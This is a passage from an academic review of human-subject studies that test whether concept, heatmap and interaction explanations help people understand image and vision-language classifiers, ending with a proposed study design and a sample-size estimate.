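Researchers have mostly tested whether people can tell what a concept stands for, which is a step before testing whether concept-based explanations help them understand a model. An explanation that attributes 40% of an output to a concept is of little use if nobody knows what the concept is.

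Liang and colleagues had 15 people name what individual neurons represented. Five saw only highlighted parts of the input that activated the neuron, which is effectively a heatmap. Their average confidence was 1.74 out of 5, and their agreement was 0.18, where 1 means full agreement and 0 the level expected by chance. A second group of five also saw other inputs that strongly activated the neuron, and their confidence was 3.67 and their agreement 0.60. A third group saw those other inputs with highlights as well, and reached 4.50 and 0.69. Adding the other inputs made the larger difference, but highlighting them still helped. In one case, the highlights showed that a neuron was responding to people holding sports equipment and not to the ground outdoors.

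Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested a similar combination for FaCT with 38 volunteers, who rated how interpretable concepts were on a scale from 1 to 5. The sample had 100 concepts from an early layer and 100 from a late one, plus 30 ordinary channels from each layer. Participants saw the ten images that most activated each concept. For FaCT's concepts, one of two versions also showed which pixels were responsible.

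The volunteers found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than the channels. Showing the pixels raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average, and by 2.5 points for a concept that responded to upward-facing curves.

Part of that increase may come from how the concepts were selected. The published comparison of the two versions covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without the pixels. Different people rated the two versions, and with 38 people in ten groups, each version probably had only about four raters. If you select concepts because one small group rated them low, another group will usually rate them higher even if nothing has changed. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues chose the curve concept from among those with the largest increases, so it is an even more selective example.

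Elisha and colleagues gave 58 participants a task with right and wrong answers. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five candidates, each illustrated by typical examples. They compared ConEx with the concept methods ACE and MCD:

| Result (%) | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 58.47 | 34.32 | 72.13 |
| Concepts judged recognisable | 49.51 | 62.28 | 70.48 |

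ConEx did best on both measures, and its lead was statistically significant. The matches are hard to compare with chance because participants could choose up to three candidates. A random guess includes the right candidate 20% of the time with one choice and 60% of the time with three.

Judgements and performance also differed for the other two methods. Participants matched ACE's concepts correctly more often than MCD's, and the difference was significant. They judged fewer of ACE's concepts recognisable, but that difference wasn't significant, so it isn't evidence that they preferred MCD's. The judgements alone gave no reason to think ACE was better.

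In a separate part of the study, people rated ConEx's lists of concepts for ten classes without seeing any other method's lists. The ratings averaged 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well the concepts fitted the class, all out of 10. The last rating is not evidence about the classifier, because a language model had proposed the concepts for each class.

A matching task would make little sense for heatmaps, which aren't meant to name concepts. Comparing them with concept-based explanations requires a task that both could help with, such as predicting the classifier's output for a new photograph. These studies don't include such a test for either FaCT or ConEx.

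### Do people find more errors?

Liang and colleagues asked ten people to sort the errors of two question-answering models into three types: the model had misread one of the inputs, had failed to connect the inputs, or had understood both but drawn the wrong conclusion. Half of the people saw the full set of explanations and half saw none.

| | Confidence, no explanations | Confidence, with explanations | Agreement, no explanations | Agreement, with explanations |
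|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple computer-generated scenes | 2.72 | 4.12 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Photographs | 2.15 | 4.21 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

The explanations made people more confident and more consistent with each other. But nobody knew the true type of each error, so the study couldn't measure whether people became more accurate. Agreement would also rise if an explanation misled everyone in the same way. The study compared the explanations with no explanations, so it doesn't show whether a heatmap would have done as well.

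A case study with one of these models uncovered a fault. Three people examined the five neurons that were most active when the model made mistakes, and saw that two of them consistently responded to questions about colour. The model answered only 5.5% of questions involving blue correctly. Liang and colleagues then searched the code and found that a widely used image-processing program had swapped the red and blue channels.

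In many of these cases, the model had connected the words of the question with the right part of the image, so a heatmap or a list of interactions could have looked fine, whereas the neurons indicated a problem with colour. This shows what concepts can add, but it doesn't show that people needed them. Sorting the wrong answers by topic might also have revealed the problem with blue, without any explanation of the model's internals.

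As an example for interactions, Lerman and colleagues trained a network on simple traffic scenes to output "stop" if a car and a yield sign were both present. Taylor-CAM often paired the sign with a car, as expected, but in other scenes it paired one car with all the others. Because the sign was red and every object had a different colour, they concluded that the network used the absence of a red car as evidence that the sign was there.

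A heatmap that only highlighted the cars would not have suggested this comparison. But the fact that the researchers noticed the shortcut isn't evidence that other people would. Testing the model on scenes with both a red car and a yield sign would show whether the researchers were right.

### The effort of reading a richer explanation

An explanation can contain useful information and still leave people worse off if they can't find it. Hase and Bansal's composite display included LIME scores, but participants who saw it gained only 0.33 points on the income records, compared with 11.25 points for those who saw LIME alone. The difference is within the margin of error, but it is still a reason not to assume that people will ignore whatever they don't need.

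An image with 49 patches and a caption with 12 tokens form 1,830 pairs, which is too many for anyone to read, so a display of interactions has to select some. FIxLIP lets the user choose one word and see its interactions with the image as an ordinary heatmap. It can also find a group of words and patches with a high joint score. Both options make the explanation readable, but the reader may miss important interactions that aren't shown.

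Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, note that a concept explanation often lists every type of object annotated in a dataset, which can mean more than 1,000 items. They cite earlier studies in which people felt overwhelmed by such lists and had trouble finding the concepts in the image. With heatmaps, people often want to see only the extremes and find the colours in between distracting, and they can't always tell what object a coloured region shows.

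Panigrahi and colleagues tested whether interactive displays help. They showed 24 people heatmaps, concepts and prototypes for a model that identifies birds. Each type came in a static version and three interactive ones:

- a slider that hid the less important parts of the explanation
- labels that connected parts of the bird with their names
- menus for changing six parts of the bird, after which the explanation and prediction were updated

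Participants preferred the labels to the static version and rated the labels as the easiest way to connect pixels with meaning. Half said the slider made explanations less overwhelming. However, ratings of how well people understood the model did not differ significantly between the versions.

The menus let participants run a perturbation method by hand. With two options for each of six parts, there were 64 possible birds. Half of the participants found this version overwhelming, and 11 had trouble separating the effects of several changes. One said it was "hard to reason about the combination of influences".

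In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one part, restored it and then changed the next. This is essentially occlusion, which can't reveal interactions. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that designers could allow only one change at a time. That would make the display easier to use but prevent people from discovering interactions for themselves. A display meant to teach interactions could instead offer a few chosen pairs of changes.

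Even so, 20 of the 24 participants found the menus useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general. The static concept explanations confused 16 participants, six of whom used the menus to work out what the explanations meant. People may therefore learn from the menus even if they complain about the effort.

The bird explanations were mock-ups that the researchers designed to be similarly difficult. Using mock-ups is a sensible way to study how people read an explanation, but it can't show whether a real method would help them understand a real model. Participants had only about two minutes to explore each explanation, and Panigrahi and colleagues did not report whether heatmaps or concepts led to more correct answers.

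The participants may also have found explanations easier to read than most people would. All 24 had an academic or research affiliation. Hase and Bansal required a course in computer science or statistics because their explanations involved conditional probabilities and other quantitative ideas. But none of these participants used the same model for months, as a doctor or an engineer might, and an explanation that is confusing for the first two minutes could become useful with practice.

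### Is it the family or the form?

If people do better with one explanation than with another, the reason may be its form (a heatmap, a rule, pairs or concepts) or the method that produced the scores. These studies varied different things:

| Study | Participants | Heatmap or single-feature scores for comparison | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | 32 | Yes, LIME | Scores or rules, both from perturbation |
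| Liang and colleagues, predicting outputs | 15 | Yes | Amount of information |
| Lerman and colleagues | 10 | Yes, Grad-CAM | Single regions or pairs, all from gradients |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | 24 | Yes, as a mock-up | Form and interactivity |
| Parchami-Araghi and colleagues | 38 | No | Concepts or channels, with or without pixels |
| Elisha and colleagues | 58 | No | Method of finding concepts |

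None of these studies showed people the same form of explanation from both families, so they provide no evidence that people understand propagation-based explanations better than perturbation-based ones, or the reverse. The cleanest comparisons of form are between methods in the same family. LIME and Anchors both use perturbation, and Grad-CAM is close to Taylor-CAM when Taylor-CAM scores single regions.

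FIxLIP and XCLIP would be good candidates for a study that separates the two. Both can score pairs of one word and one patch for the same CLIP model, so two groups could see identical displays with scores from different families. A third group could see a heatmap made from FIxLIP's own scores. Baniecki and colleagues give a formula for this, which adds a share of each interaction to the single-feature score:

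score of i in the heatmap = eᵢ + p × Σ eᵢⱼ, summed over all other features j

Here eᵢ is the score of feature i, eᵢⱼ is its interaction with feature j, and p is the probability that a feature stays visible. For "not" in "not very good" with p = 0.5, this gives −1.375 + 0.5 × (−3.25 + 0.75) = −2.625, which is the word's Banzhaf value. The heatmap and the pairs would then come from the same masks and fit, so any difference between the two groups would be due to the form of the explanation.

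The task for all three groups could be to predict whether a changed caption would raise or lower the similarity. The study would have to be much larger than the earlier ones. Each group would need about 370 independent answers, instead of 60, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 55% to 65% correct, the size of the effect that Liang and colleagues found for questions about images. If each person gave 20 answers, each group would need at least 19 people, and probably more, because answers from the same person tend to be alike.
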